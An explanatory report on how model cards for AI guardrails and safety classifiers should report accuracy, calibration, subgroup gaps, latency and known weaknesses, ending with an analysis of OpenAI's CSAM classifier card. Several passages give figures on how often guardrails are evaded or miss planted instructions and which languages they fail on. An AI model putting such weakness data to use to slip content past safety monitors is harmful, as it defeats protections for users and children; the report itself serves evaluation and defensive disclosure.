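Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 verdicts. It is 95% confident in each of 600 verdicts, and 85% of those are right. It is 70% confident in each of the other 400, and 70% of those are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured this for 13 guard models on seven test sets. Average errors ranged from 8.75 points, for their own model, to 25.8. The error for a single tool also varied widely between test sets. Llama Guard 3 was off by 2.5 points on one set of chatbot responses and by 26.6 on another, so a buyer would learn little from one average on a card. The researchers also counted overconfident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. If an operator sends only uncertain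 items to moderators, the moderators will never see these errors.

Good calibration makes that division of labour possible. When Na's own guard, which doesn't reason, handed off the least confident half of its verdicts, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, argue for calibrating "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Using a separate error estimator for each type of verdict brought the final decisions closer to the operator's policy in all 60 of their comparisons.

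Developers can often improve calibration with little effort. *UniGuard* (2026) describes temperature scaling, in which the developer divides the model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on separate data. This makes overconfident scores less extreme without changing which label scores highest. It reduced the calibration error of Na's guard from 4.3% to 1.5%. But it also changes what a threshold means. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and a site with a threshold of 0.8 would stop flagging content that used to score between 0.80 and 0.94. The card should state whether its thresholds apply before or after any such adjustment.

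Calibration also depends on prevalence. If 80% of the items that score 0.8 are violations on a test set that is half violations, that score is four times as common among violations as among harmless items. On a service where one item in a thousand is a violation, an item with the same score has only about a 0.4% chance of being one. Lek and colleagues' model assumes that violating and harmless items are equally common when it converts its scores to probabilities, so a buyer whose service rarely sees violations would have to correct those probabilities.

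### Uncertainty

Suppose a developer tests a tool on 300 violating items and the tool misses none. The card could report 100% recall, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. If it were 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 items would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the usual cut-off for ruling something out. As a shortcut, when a test of n items finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n.

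If the tool made some errors, the card should give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. A tool that catches 18 of 20 items and one that catches 900 of 1,000 both have 90% recall. The interval is about 70% to 97% for the first and 88% to 92% for the second.

Measuring false positive rates requires large samples because the rates that matter are small. XSTest, a popular test for false alarms, has 250 safe prompts. A tool that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of 1.2%. In the live-service example, precision would be 47% at a false positive rate of 0.1% but only 7% at 1.2%, and a buyer could not tell from XSTest which to expect.

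A confidence interval accounts for chance in which items ended up in the test set, but not for differences between the test set and real traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for a guardrail on a small, hand-written set that includes deliberately difficult examples. It warns against treating those figures as rates for live traffic, which would have to be estimated from a separate representative sample.

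### Breakdowns by subgroup

The average for eleven languages on the clinics' card could have hidden very poor performance in one of them. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 violating items, 900 in English and 100 in Thai. If the tool caught 855 of the English items (95%) and 45 of the Thai ones (45%), its overall recall would be 90%. If the developer gave the two languages equal weight, the average would be 70%. Both figures are correct, but a Thai website couldn't tell from either that the tool misses more than half of violations in Thai.

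Published averages weight datasets differently. Artificial Analysis gave its three datasets equal weight so that the largest would not dominate, while Na weighted datasets by size. A card should state which method the developer used and include the result for each dataset.

Performance can vary widely between subgroups. Sandoval and Topcu tested Llama Guard 3 on ten families of harmful content and found that it missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of violations, depending on the family. The smaller version of Meta's attack detector nearly matches the larger one in English, with an AUC of 0.995 against 0.998, but across several languages it scores 0.942 against 0.995. Subgroups can also differ in false alarms. Na's guard had an average precision of 81.7% on text but 67.7% on images, while recall fell by only about five points.

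Intervals matter most for small subgroups. In the Thai example, 45 catches out of 100 give an interval of about 36% to 55%, which is enough to show that the tool is weak in Thai. If the developer divides the Thai items evenly among ten categories and the tool catches four of the ten hate speech items, the interval runs from 17% to 69%. With an interval that wide, a reviewer should treat Thai hate speech as untested and ask for more examples.

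A card with many subgroups will also contain some differences that arose by chance. In its safety report on the GPT-Image-2.5 models, OpenAI puts an asterisk beside each difference from the previous model that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if nothing had changed. It notes that sample sizes vary between policy areas and that it did not adjust for making many comparisons. In 20 comparisons between identical models, about one would get an asterisk by chance.

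### Latency and cost

Latency is the time a check takes. A card should give the median and, because users notice slow checks, the 95th percentile, which is the time within which 95% of checks finish. In OpenAI's guardrail tests, GPT-4.1 mini had a median of 1.5 seconds and a 95th percentile of 2.1 seconds, while GPT-5's figures were 7.4 and 12.2 seconds.

These figures mean little without the test conditions. Meta's card gives 92.4 milliseconds for its larger attack detector and 19.3 for the smaller one, and names the processor and the input length (512 tokens). Artificial Analysis timed requests one at a time, so its figures don't show how a tool would perform on a busy server. Buyers can measure speed themselves with OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, but by default it times only 25 checks, so a 95th percentile would depend on the slowest one or two.

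Slow checks can reduce the protection a product gets. If a tool's median response time is 1.5 seconds, The Coral Project's 300-millisecond limit would let more than half of all comments through unchecked, regardless of the recall reported on the card.

The guardrail's position affects how much delay users notice. Artificial Analysis points out that an input check can often run alongside the main model, while an output check may have to hold back the answer. One solution is to check the answer after each sentence. Na's guard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If a tool had a 1% false positive rate per sentence and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 18% of harmless 20-sentence answers. A model card for a tool that checks each sentence should give the false positive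 rate per answer.

Processing time per check matters because a guardrail runs on every item. Na's guard took 67.6 milliseconds per verdict on one graphics processor, and the reasoning guard took 10.12 seconds. Checking a million items one at a time would therefore take about 19 hours of processor time with Na's guard and 2,800 hours with the reasoning guard. Flags also add labor costs. In the live-service example, the tool raises 10,890 flags per million items, which would take moderators about 91 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

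### Choosing between errors

With these numbers, a reviewer can work out what each threshold would do in a particular product. Suppose a creative-writing tool and a crisis line both use a classifier with the recall figures in the first row of the threshold table. Each receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of which the classifier should flag.

| False positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
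|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 76 | 99 |
| 10% | 68 | 32 | 990 |

Moving to the higher rate catches 44 more messages but raises 891 more false alarms. In the writing tool, a flag blocks the prompt, so hundreds of novelists could not write an ordinary murder scene. The company would probably choose 1%, or look for a better classifier. On the crisis line, a flag moves a message to the top of a counsellor's queue. If a false alarm takes a minute to read, the extra flags would take up about 15 hours of staff time, and 44 people in danger would get help sooner. The crisis line would probably accept that. It would still miss 32 people a day, so counsellors would have to read the unflagged messages too.

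If the scores are calibrated on the product's own traffic, the relative cost of the two errors gives the threshold directly:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The score above which a tool should flag an item depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The threshold should be 0.5 for a writing tool whose operators consider the two errors equally bad, and 0.01 for a crisis line whose operators consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

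The table below lists the numbers a card should print and the decision each one serves.

| Number on the card | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Recall and false positive rate at a stated threshold | Whether the tool is good enough to consider |
| Prevalence and make-up of the test set | How to predict precision and moderators' workload on the buyer's own traffic |
| Recall at several fixed false positive rates | Where to set the threshold |
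| Calibration error and overconfident errors for each test set | Whether to treat scores as probabilities and send only uncertain items to moderators |
| Number of items and 95% interval for each result | Whether a difference between two tools is real |
| Results by category, language and medium | Where to add human review or use another tool |
| Median and 95th-percentile latency, with hardware, input length and load | Where to place the check and how long to wait for it |
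| Cost per thousand checks | Whether to screen all traffic or only part of it |

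## How should a card describe the tool's known weaknesses?

Breakdowns by subgroup show where a tool does badly, and the card should describe these weaknesses specifically enough for an operator to act on them. A warning that the model "may make mistakes" doesn't help, because it is true of every classifier.

A useful entry has four parts: the condition in which the tool fails, the size of the error, how the developer measured it, and what the operator can do. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, supply enough detail for an example. They placed violating passages inside harmless Wikipedia text of different lengths and ran 15 guardrails on the results. For Llama Guard 3, the generic warning could become this entry:

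| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Long inputs in which only a small part breaks the policy |
| Size of the error | Recall falls from 66% at about 250 words to 38% at 1,000 and 15% at 32,000. The false positive rate falls from 8% to 2%. |
| How measured | Violating and harmless passages inside Wikipedia text, 30,400 test inputs across eight lengths |
| What the operator can do | Split long inputs into pieces of up to 512 words, check each piece, and flag the whole input if the tool flags any of them. Allow for the extra processing and measure false alarms again. |

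The fall in false alarms belongs in the entry because it could mislead an operator. If users began pasting in longer documents, the operator would see fewer flags and fewer complaints, and might think the tool had improved.

A card should also give evidence for any workaround it recommends, because a workaround that helps one tool may not help another. When Chen and colleagues split up inputs that a guardrail had passed whole, Llama Guard 3's average score over five tests rose by 26 points. PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs better, did not improve.

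### Alarming words in harmless text

A classifier can learn to react to a word regardless of its meaning, as Perspective did with "gay". *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" used to mean stopping a computer process. The paper's classifier wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (4.8%).

Guard models can wrongly flag harmless prompts more often when the prompts contain several alarming words instead of one. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Granite, IBM's guard model, flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three. Lek and colleagues' own model flagged none of the 339 prompts, so its false positive rate on prompts like these is probably below 1%.

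Test sets of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult overstate how often a guardrail will wrongly flag requests in an ordinary service. Versions of the guardrail in *PGuard* (2026) flagged 6% to 15% of the prompts in two such sets, but only about 4% to 5% of real harmless queries. An IT help desk should plan for the higher rate, because many of its routine requests, such as how to kill a process, resemble the difficult prompts.

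### Dialects and languages

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 guardrails on 1,341 messages in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. These are the F1 scores for four of the tools:

| Tool | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 79% | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 54% | 66% | 74% |
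| WildGuard | 79% | 69% | 39% | 2% |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 67% | 1% | 18% | 1% |

The high scores are less impressive than they look because about 77% of the messages are violations. A tool that flagged every message would score 87%, which is higher than the average of any of the 13 tools. The very low scores are more informative. WildGuard's 2% in Tamil means it missed more than 98% of the violations. Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil than in Singlish, so a reviewer can't assume that a tool gets worse as the language gets further from English. The comparison is a little unfair to Amazon because some of the messages came from a search for errors in five tools, including Amazon's.

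Dialect can also cause false alarms. Singlish speakers express frustration by talking about jumping onto the metro track, and most of the guardrails flagged the phrase as self-harm. An operator in Singapore could send self-harm flags to local moderators before taking any other action.

For tools that read a written policy, the language the policy is written in also affects accuracy. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on conversations in English and ten African languages. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 95% when everything was in English, 81% when only the conversation was in an African language, and 52% when both the conversation and the policy were. An operator could avoid much of that loss by keeping the policy in English. That would not help with DynaGuard, which scored 68% with an English policy and 75% with a translated one.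 Some of the losses may come from poor translations, since the study used Google Translate and had native speakers check samples in only four languages.

A card that names only the language may still describe a weakness too broadly. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, 2026) compared classifiers on six varieties of Arabic and found large performance gaps between the better-resourced varieties and those of the Maghreb, such as Moroccan and Algerian. Naming the dialect in a model's prompt did not improve the results.

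### Categories with poor recall

A card should distinguish poor recall in a category the tool claims to cover from a lack of coverage. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen et al., 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 items built from over 150 real policies. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of violations in cybersecurity, 29% in code generation and 4% under the EU's AI Act. None of its categories deals with the practices that the AI Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation, so the 4% reflects a use Meta did not design it for. An operator who needs that coverage should use a different tool, but moderators may be able to make up for poor recall in a category the tool claims to cover.

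An update can improve a tool's performance in one category and weaken it in another. On items based on Instagram's rules, Llama Guard's F1 on misinformation rose from 5% in version 1 to 69% in version 4, but its F1 on hate speech fell from 78% in version 3 to 73% in version 4.

In Kang and colleagues' tests, guardrails averaged 70% precision and 48% recall on social media items. Half of the test items were harmless, so those averages imply that the typical tool missed about half of the violations and also flagged roughly 20% of the harmless items, which were deliberately close to violations. Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails tend to miss more violations in exchange for fewer false alarms, but the typical tool had a problem with both.

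### Unfamiliar and long inputs

A tool may also fail on content unlike anything in its training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a public attack detector had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but caught none of the attacks in 200 examples from a set published after the detector's release, for an F1 of zero.

Many chat classifiers have had little exposure to records of AI agents at work. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), with the false positive rate limited to 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of cases in which a user had broken a harmful task into smaller steps, but only 49% of cases in which someone had planted instructions in material the agent was reading. Even with the benchmark's own policy, those figures rose only to 89% and 52%, so an operator worried about planted instructions would need another detector.

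Long inputs cause trouble for at least two reasons, which need different remedies. One is that some tools cut the text off. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guardrail that checks a chatbot's answers against a source passage. The passage came first in the input, so a 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. To fix this, the operator has to raise the limit or split the text.

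Other tools read the whole input but miss the violation among the harmless text. Chen and colleagues separated this effect from that of length by also testing inputs filled with copies of the violating passage. Between the shortest and longest inputs, average recall fell from 85% to 68% with copies and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, so most of the loss came from the filler. Long inputs also broke WildGuard's output format. At 32,000 words, 40% of its answers were unreadable, and the result depends on whether the product allows or blocks an input when the tool fails.

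A card that reports a result for "multi-turn" inputs should give their length and describe what the other messages contained. When Chen and colleagues used real chats as filler, the average recall of six guardrails fell from 69% to 27%, but Kang and colleagues found that most guardrails did better on conversations than on single requests. Chen and colleagues' filler had nothing to do with the violation, whereas the user's intent gradually became clear in Kang and colleagues' conversations.

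### The wording of the policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied models that read a policy and decide whether an AI agent has broken it. They reworded a policy, had three people confirm that each new version meant the same thing, and counted the verdicts that changed. Because these models sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing else has changed, they subtracted a baseline:

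excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change when the same prompt runs again

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when it ran again without rewording, so comparing against a rerun made a big difference. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest excess over its rerun rate for a single type of rewording, 10.4%, when the researchers rearranged the policy's sentences. DeepSeek-V3.2's excess reached 9.1% when they moved the policy's exceptions to the front. The larger GPT-5.6-sol had no excess.

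Weng and colleagues propose publishing these results in a "Judge Card". They recommend computing the results for the policy in use, because GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess rate of the four smaller models under one policy and the highest under another.

A tool's verdicts can also depend too little on the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the rule that each violating item had broken, which made "safe" the right verdict. DynaGuard, a model built for customer-written policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, compared with 64% for a small general-purpose model. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem in image guardrails.

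Some policies ask for judgments that no tool can make from text alone. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes guardrails for chatbots that advise refugees. The guardrails often approved answers without being able to check facts such as whether an aid organisation existed. Their scores also differed between identical English and Farsi policies. Web search can help the underlying model check facts, although 90% of verdicts in a demonstration were the same with and without such tools. Operators of any tool should keep a set of labelled items and rerun it after every edit to the policy.

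### Deliberate evasion and the security section

All these weaknesses can appear without anyone trying to cause them. Kang and colleagues also tested the five strongest guardrails against deliberate evasion by altering violating items that all five had originally caught. The altered items got past WildGuard 20% of the time and the larger Granite Guardian 93% of the time. A card can give a figure like this, with the date and general type of test, without printing the altered items.

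The original model card has no obvious place for a tool's known weaknesses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes adding a tenth section with five fields.

| Field | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | How sensitive the data is, how many people have access, and what an attacker could gain |
| Training and evaluation data | Where the data came from, and any cleaning or training meant to resist attacks |
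| Model security | Protective changes to the model, inspections and watermarks |
| Stealing and inference attacks | Limits on queries, monitoring of users, logins and secure storage, to stop people copying the model or extracting its data |
| Security testing | Whether anyone has tried to break the model, and the results |

The developer of a classifier that anyone can download would have to leave most of the fourth field blank, because its contents depend on the company running the classifier. Appel warns that people filling in the section may lack the information and write something false, and that an honest entry could help attackers.

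### Does disclosure help evaders?

François and colleagues think secrecy is weak protection, though they accept that the fear of helping people evade a tool is legitimate. They argue that attackers find weaknesses for themselves, and that the usual practice in cybersecurity is to build several layers of defence so that no single failure lets an attack through. Operators can't build those layers without knowing where the gaps are. For example, some detectors of new CSAM are trained on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The two kinds miss different material, but a buyer usually can't find out which kind a vendor sells.

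There is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses without a card. Chua and colleagues found errors in commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI with an automated search that sent messages and read the verdicts. But such a search only works if people can query the tool freely. Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in most countries, and anyone who tested a platform's classifier with it would risk being reported each time. Keeping weaknesses secret therefore gives more protection in child safety, which François and colleagues write about, than in ordinary moderation. The cybersecurity principle they cite is also against relying on secrecy alone, so it is compatible with keeping some details private.

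Publishing some weaknesses helps evaders much more than publishing others. Someone trying to get abuse past a tool gains nothing from knowing that it overreacts to the word "kill", but needs no skill to exploit the fact that it misses nearly all violations in Tamil. Without a card, people who post abuse in Tamil may well discover this before the operator does, because they will soon notice that their posts stay up, while the operator can't see the misses in its logs. An operator who knows about the weakness can send Tamil messages to moderators, and the published figure then loses most of its value to evaders. If the operator can't afford moderators, publication may do more harm than good.

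Neither side measures how much evasion a published card causes. Appel suggests comparing how often attacks succeed against systems documented with and without the security section. This comparison would test the effect of disclosure only if some of the attackers had read the cards.

### Middle courses

Developers can tell operators more than they tell the public. Abdullahi and colleagues publish overall trends and comparisons but hold back inputs that others could reuse to get past a guardrail. Chua and colleagues planned to release their test data under terms of use, after checking each applicant's research purpose. A developer could divide a card's weakness entries in a similar way:

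| Type of entry | Public card | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Full results | The same |
| Poor recall by language or category | The gap, its rough size and the remedy | Exact figures with intervals |
| Deliberate evasion | Type and date of test, overall success rate | Results for each type of attack |
| Items that got past the tool | None | Only those needed to test a remedy |

François and colleagues suggest closed evaluation servers for child safety. A trusted body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children would hold a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their models and receive results by type of content and group of people, ready to include in a model card. Developers who can't legally access such images could also test their tools this way.

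A small company or an independent researcher may not get through vetting, so the public column has to contain enough for a buyer to rule a tool out. A Tamil forum, for example, needs to know that the tool misses most violations in Tamil, though it doesn't need the exact recall figure.

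## What does a detailed card look like in practice?

OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026), published with the classifier on 16 November, has most of the entries discussed so far. ROOST, a launch partner, calls it the first model card for a CSAM classifier. Reviewers have to take more of it on trust than usual, because hardly any outsiders may legally hold the images needed to repeat the tests.

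### Why nobody had published one

Companies look for CSAM mainly with hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images already identified as CSAM, so companies need classifiers to find new material. In April 2026 François and colleagues counted fewer than five such classifiers on the market. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API made up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclosed using. Thorn reports that Safer flagged more than 3.8 million files as suspected new CSAM in 2025. Without a model card, a prospective buyer can't tell how many of those flags were likely to be correct, or how much Safer missed.

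François and colleagues attribute the silence mostly to economics. Developers of general AI models compete for customers, who can pass over a poorly documented model. Child safety has few sellers and few buyers, and switching tools is expensive. No developer wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures when competitors had published none for comparison. François and colleagues still wanted developers to publish whatever tests they had done, along with the limits of those tests.

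Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that fear of criticism and legal liability also discourages disclosure. Three of its five authors also wrote the April article, and one of them, François, is ROOST's founding president. Their praise for OpenAI therefore comes from people who had campaigned for such a card, although they also criticise it.

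ROOST had already tried to put some pressure on developers through Coop, whose default model cards show empty fields. A blank is more embarrassing for a developer once a competitor has filled in the same field.

In April, François and colleagues listed questions that a safety engineer usually couldn't answer about the tools on the market. OpenAI's card addresses most of them.

| Question in April | What OpenAI's card provides |
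|---|---|
| Did the developer train the tool on confirmed abuse images, or combine a nudity detector with an age estimator? | Training on confirmed cases |
| How much AI-generated material does it miss? | Separate results for photographic and AI-generated images |
| Do its errors vary with gender and skin tone? | Results by sex and by race, but race is a poor guide to skin tone |
| Do they vary with age? | Results by age, which are weaker for the youngest children |
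| Does it work as well on video as on still images? | A statement that OpenAI has not tested video |

### Definitions and data

OpenAI's card defines the classifier's categories, and a reviewer should start with those definitions because a flag may lead to a report to the authorities. One early tester tried the classifier on a borderline case, drawings and animations that sexualise children. A company needs to know whether its own policy and the law where it operates treat these like photographs, or its moderators will receive flags they have no rule for.

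An image classifier also covers only part of what a child-safety policy usually forbids. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) lists grooming and sexual role play involving minors among the company's banned uses. A buyer with similar rules would need other tools for text.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped OpenAI gain controlled access to images from past cases, which OpenAI used to train and test the classifier. According to François and colleagues, this matters to a buyer because a model trained on confirmed abuse can recognise it when the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A nudity detector combined with an age estimator is likely to miss such images.

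Past cases have a drawback as test data, though, because an image becomes a case only after somebody has found and reported it. ROOST points out that a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, so the test images may resemble the material those companies already find. Recall could be lower on abuse that nobody has found yet, and no test built from past cases would reveal it. Rodriguez and colleagues expect results to differ for classifiers built on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database.

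The card also has a section on deduplication, the removal of repeated images. This matters here because the same pictures circulate for years in resized and cropped versions. If one version were in the training data and another in the test set, the classifier could score well by recognising a picture it had already seen. A reviewer should check whether OpenAI removed only exact copies or also altered ones and other pictures from the same series.

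### Photographs and AI-generated images

ROOST reports that the card gives results for both photographic and AI-generated material. A combined figure would soon be out of date, because the mix is changing quickly. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse material, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. If a classifier had lower recall on AI-generated images than on photographs, its overall recall would fall as the AI-generated share grew, even if the model stayed the same.

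The classifier also gives a separate signal that an image may be AI-generated. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's claim that no other broadly available CSAM classifier has this feature. Investigators could use the signal to help identify cases where a child may be in immediate danger, but an AI-generated image may still have a real victim. The Free Press Journal reports that a British service for removing intimate images had received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or altered pictures of them.

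### Results by race, age and sex

In the card, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

The gap looks even larger when measured by misses. The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and 9.7% to 15.5% of the others, so it was two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of a Black child. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 abusive images, 200 of them of Black children. At these rates, the classifier would miss about 77 of the 200 and between 78 and 124 of the other 800. Black children would appear in 20% of the abusive images but in 38% to 50% of the missed ones.

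Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if the test set had contained only 100 abusive images tagged as Black, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 70%, well below the figure for any other group. The cause is still unclear. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or the images in that group may have been of poorer quality or shown different kinds of abuse. More training images would help only with the first problem. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI should investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement.

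In the meantime, an operator could catch more abuse of Black children by lowering the threshold for all images, but this would also produce more false alarms from everyone's uploads. Setting a lower threshold only for Black children would require software to guess the race of every child in every uploaded picture, which would introduce other errors and legal problems.

The US racial categories are also a weak point. Rodriguez and colleagues object that they don't measure appearance, which is what an image classifier works from. A company in Brazil or India could not easily map its users onto those categories. Results by skin tone, which François and colleagues had asked for in April, would be easier to apply in other countries.

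ROOST reports that the card openly documents weaker performance on images of the youngest children. These children are also the least able to report abuse themselves, so a platform can't rely on user reports to catch what the tool misses. Which age results matter most depends on the images a platform expects to receive. Most of the AI-generated images that the IWF assessed showed girls and children aged seven to 13, so a service that generates images should look at the results for those groups first.

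### Results on live traffic

OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse.

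If the existing tool flags 100 images and the new one flags 52, and both find the same number of abusive images, then precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or 1.92. The rise in precision follows from the drop in flags, so a reviewer should count the two as one piece of evidence.

The comparison also does not establish the actual precision. The table shows two invented cases consistent with the comparison, both for a service where the existing tool flags 1,000 images.

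| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images found by either tool | 50 | 400 |
| Existing tool's precision | 5% | 40% |
| New classifier's precision | 10% | 77% |
| Existing tool's false alarms | 950 | 600 |
| New classifier's false alarms | 470 | 120 |

In case A, nine in ten flags would still be wrong. In case B, most flags would be right, and false alarms would have fallen by 80%. The existing tool's precision can't be above about 52%, because the new classifier would then have correctly flagged more abusive images than the total number it flagged.

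The change would help moderators less than the 48% might suggest. They would spend less time on harmless pictures, and fewer innocent users would have a stranger examine their family photos. But moderators would still see about as many abusive images, so the most distressing part of their work would stay the same.

The comparison also doesn't give the classifier's recall on live traffic, because two tools that each missed half of all abuse would still find the same number of images. The two tools might also find different images. Suppose each finds 80 abusive images, 60 of which are the same. Replacing the old tool with the new one would lose 20 images that the old one caught, while running both would find 100. A company that already has a classifier should therefore measure the overlap before it switches.

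Newsroom America's account doesn't name the existing tool. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used Thorn's classifier to look for new CSAM in uploads. If OpenAI was still using it a year later, the comparison would also be rare evidence about a competitor's product.

According to ROOST, OpenAI explains in the card why precision can be very different on real traffic than on a test set, because abusive images are normally much rarer in real traffic. Precision in practice can be very low. In 2025 Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected CSAM with NCMEC. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the reports, or about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest. Scanning the web is a different task from screening uploads, so this rate doesn't carry over to OpenAI's classifier, but it is a reason for buyers of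 any detection tool to have people review flags before reporting them.

### What the early testers found

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each measured something different.

| Tester | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image-generating models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | How often lower-scoring flags are right |
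| invideo AI, which makes video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How many of the other cases were harmless |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | How many harmless drawings it would flag |

The 72% applies only to the images with the highest scores. A correct flag also may not lead to a ban, because that depends on the company's rules and what else it knows about the account. The figures therefore don't show that the classifier works three times as well at fal as at invideo AI.

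The fal result is the most useful of the three for a buyer deciding what a flag should trigger. Up to 28 in 100 high-confidence flags may have been false alarms, although some could have been already known abuse images. That precision is good for a review queue but much too low for automatically reporting people to the authorities. If the 72% figure comes from only 25 flags, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 86%.

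### The launch version and its uses

OpenAI includes a section on how it selected the version of the classifier that it launched. Few of the cards discussed so far have one, but it is useful because a developer can use an improved classifier to reduce moderators' work or to find more abuse. In the live-traffic comparison, the classifier found about as much abuse as before with far fewer flags. A lower threshold would have given moderators as much work as before and probably found more abuse. OpenAI's choice may not suit a service with plenty of moderators and many young users.

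Customers can make that choice themselves to some extent. The classifier returns risk scores, which moderators can use to decide what to look at first. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the card covers the trade-off between precision and recall in substantial detail. A customer can use that detail to pick a starting threshold, then adjust it after reviewing its own flags.

The card also has sections on intended uses and on fitting the classifier into a larger child-safety system. Rodriguez and colleagues describe several uses for such classifiers, including filtering uploads, ranking cases for investigators and helping to identify victims. The same error has different effects in each. If investigators will eventually review the whole queue, a low score for an image of a Black child delays their review of it. If a website uses the score to decide what to publish, the image goes online without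 anyone at the company looking at it.

A customer will still need hash matching for known images. OpenAI recommends several layers of detection to developers of higher-risk products. Its general moderation model checks for sexual content involving minors only in text, and OpenAI warns that the model is no substitute for a dedicated CSAM detector.

Video is the most serious limit that OpenAI states. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that the IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos that year, up from 13 the year before. Over half were in the category British analysts use for the most extreme material. A website could run the classifier on still frames from each video, but that use is untested. False alarms would also add up. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless images and its errors were independent, checking 100 frames per video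 would flag about 9.5% of harmless videos at least once. The true figure would probably be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but establishing it would require a test on video.

### What a buyer can check

A buyer can't lawfully collect images to repeat OpenAI's tests. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that US law prevents companies from testing their AI models even with simulated CSAM. The uploads in the live-traffic evaluation are private. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the recall figures, the racial gap or the 48% reduction. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has begun a study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are.

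Once the classifier is running, a customer can calculate its precision from reviewed flags. The customer can also get a rough estimate of recall, without collecting any illegal material, by running both hash matching and the classifier on every upload and checking the logs for the share of known abuse images that the classifier also flagged. A low share would be a clear warning that the classifier misses abuse images, but a high share would be weaker evidence of good recall, since the classifier may have been trained on some of those images and the customer needs it to find new ones.

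Comparing products is harder because, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, the other developers publish no model cards. A buyer who sees the 61.3% figure might reject OpenAI's classifier for a competitor's without being able to tell whether that tool misses fewer images of Black children or more. Until another developer publishes comparable results, that buyer may end up with a worse tool, and will have penalised the only company that published such a figure.

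## What do published guardrail cards contain and leave out?

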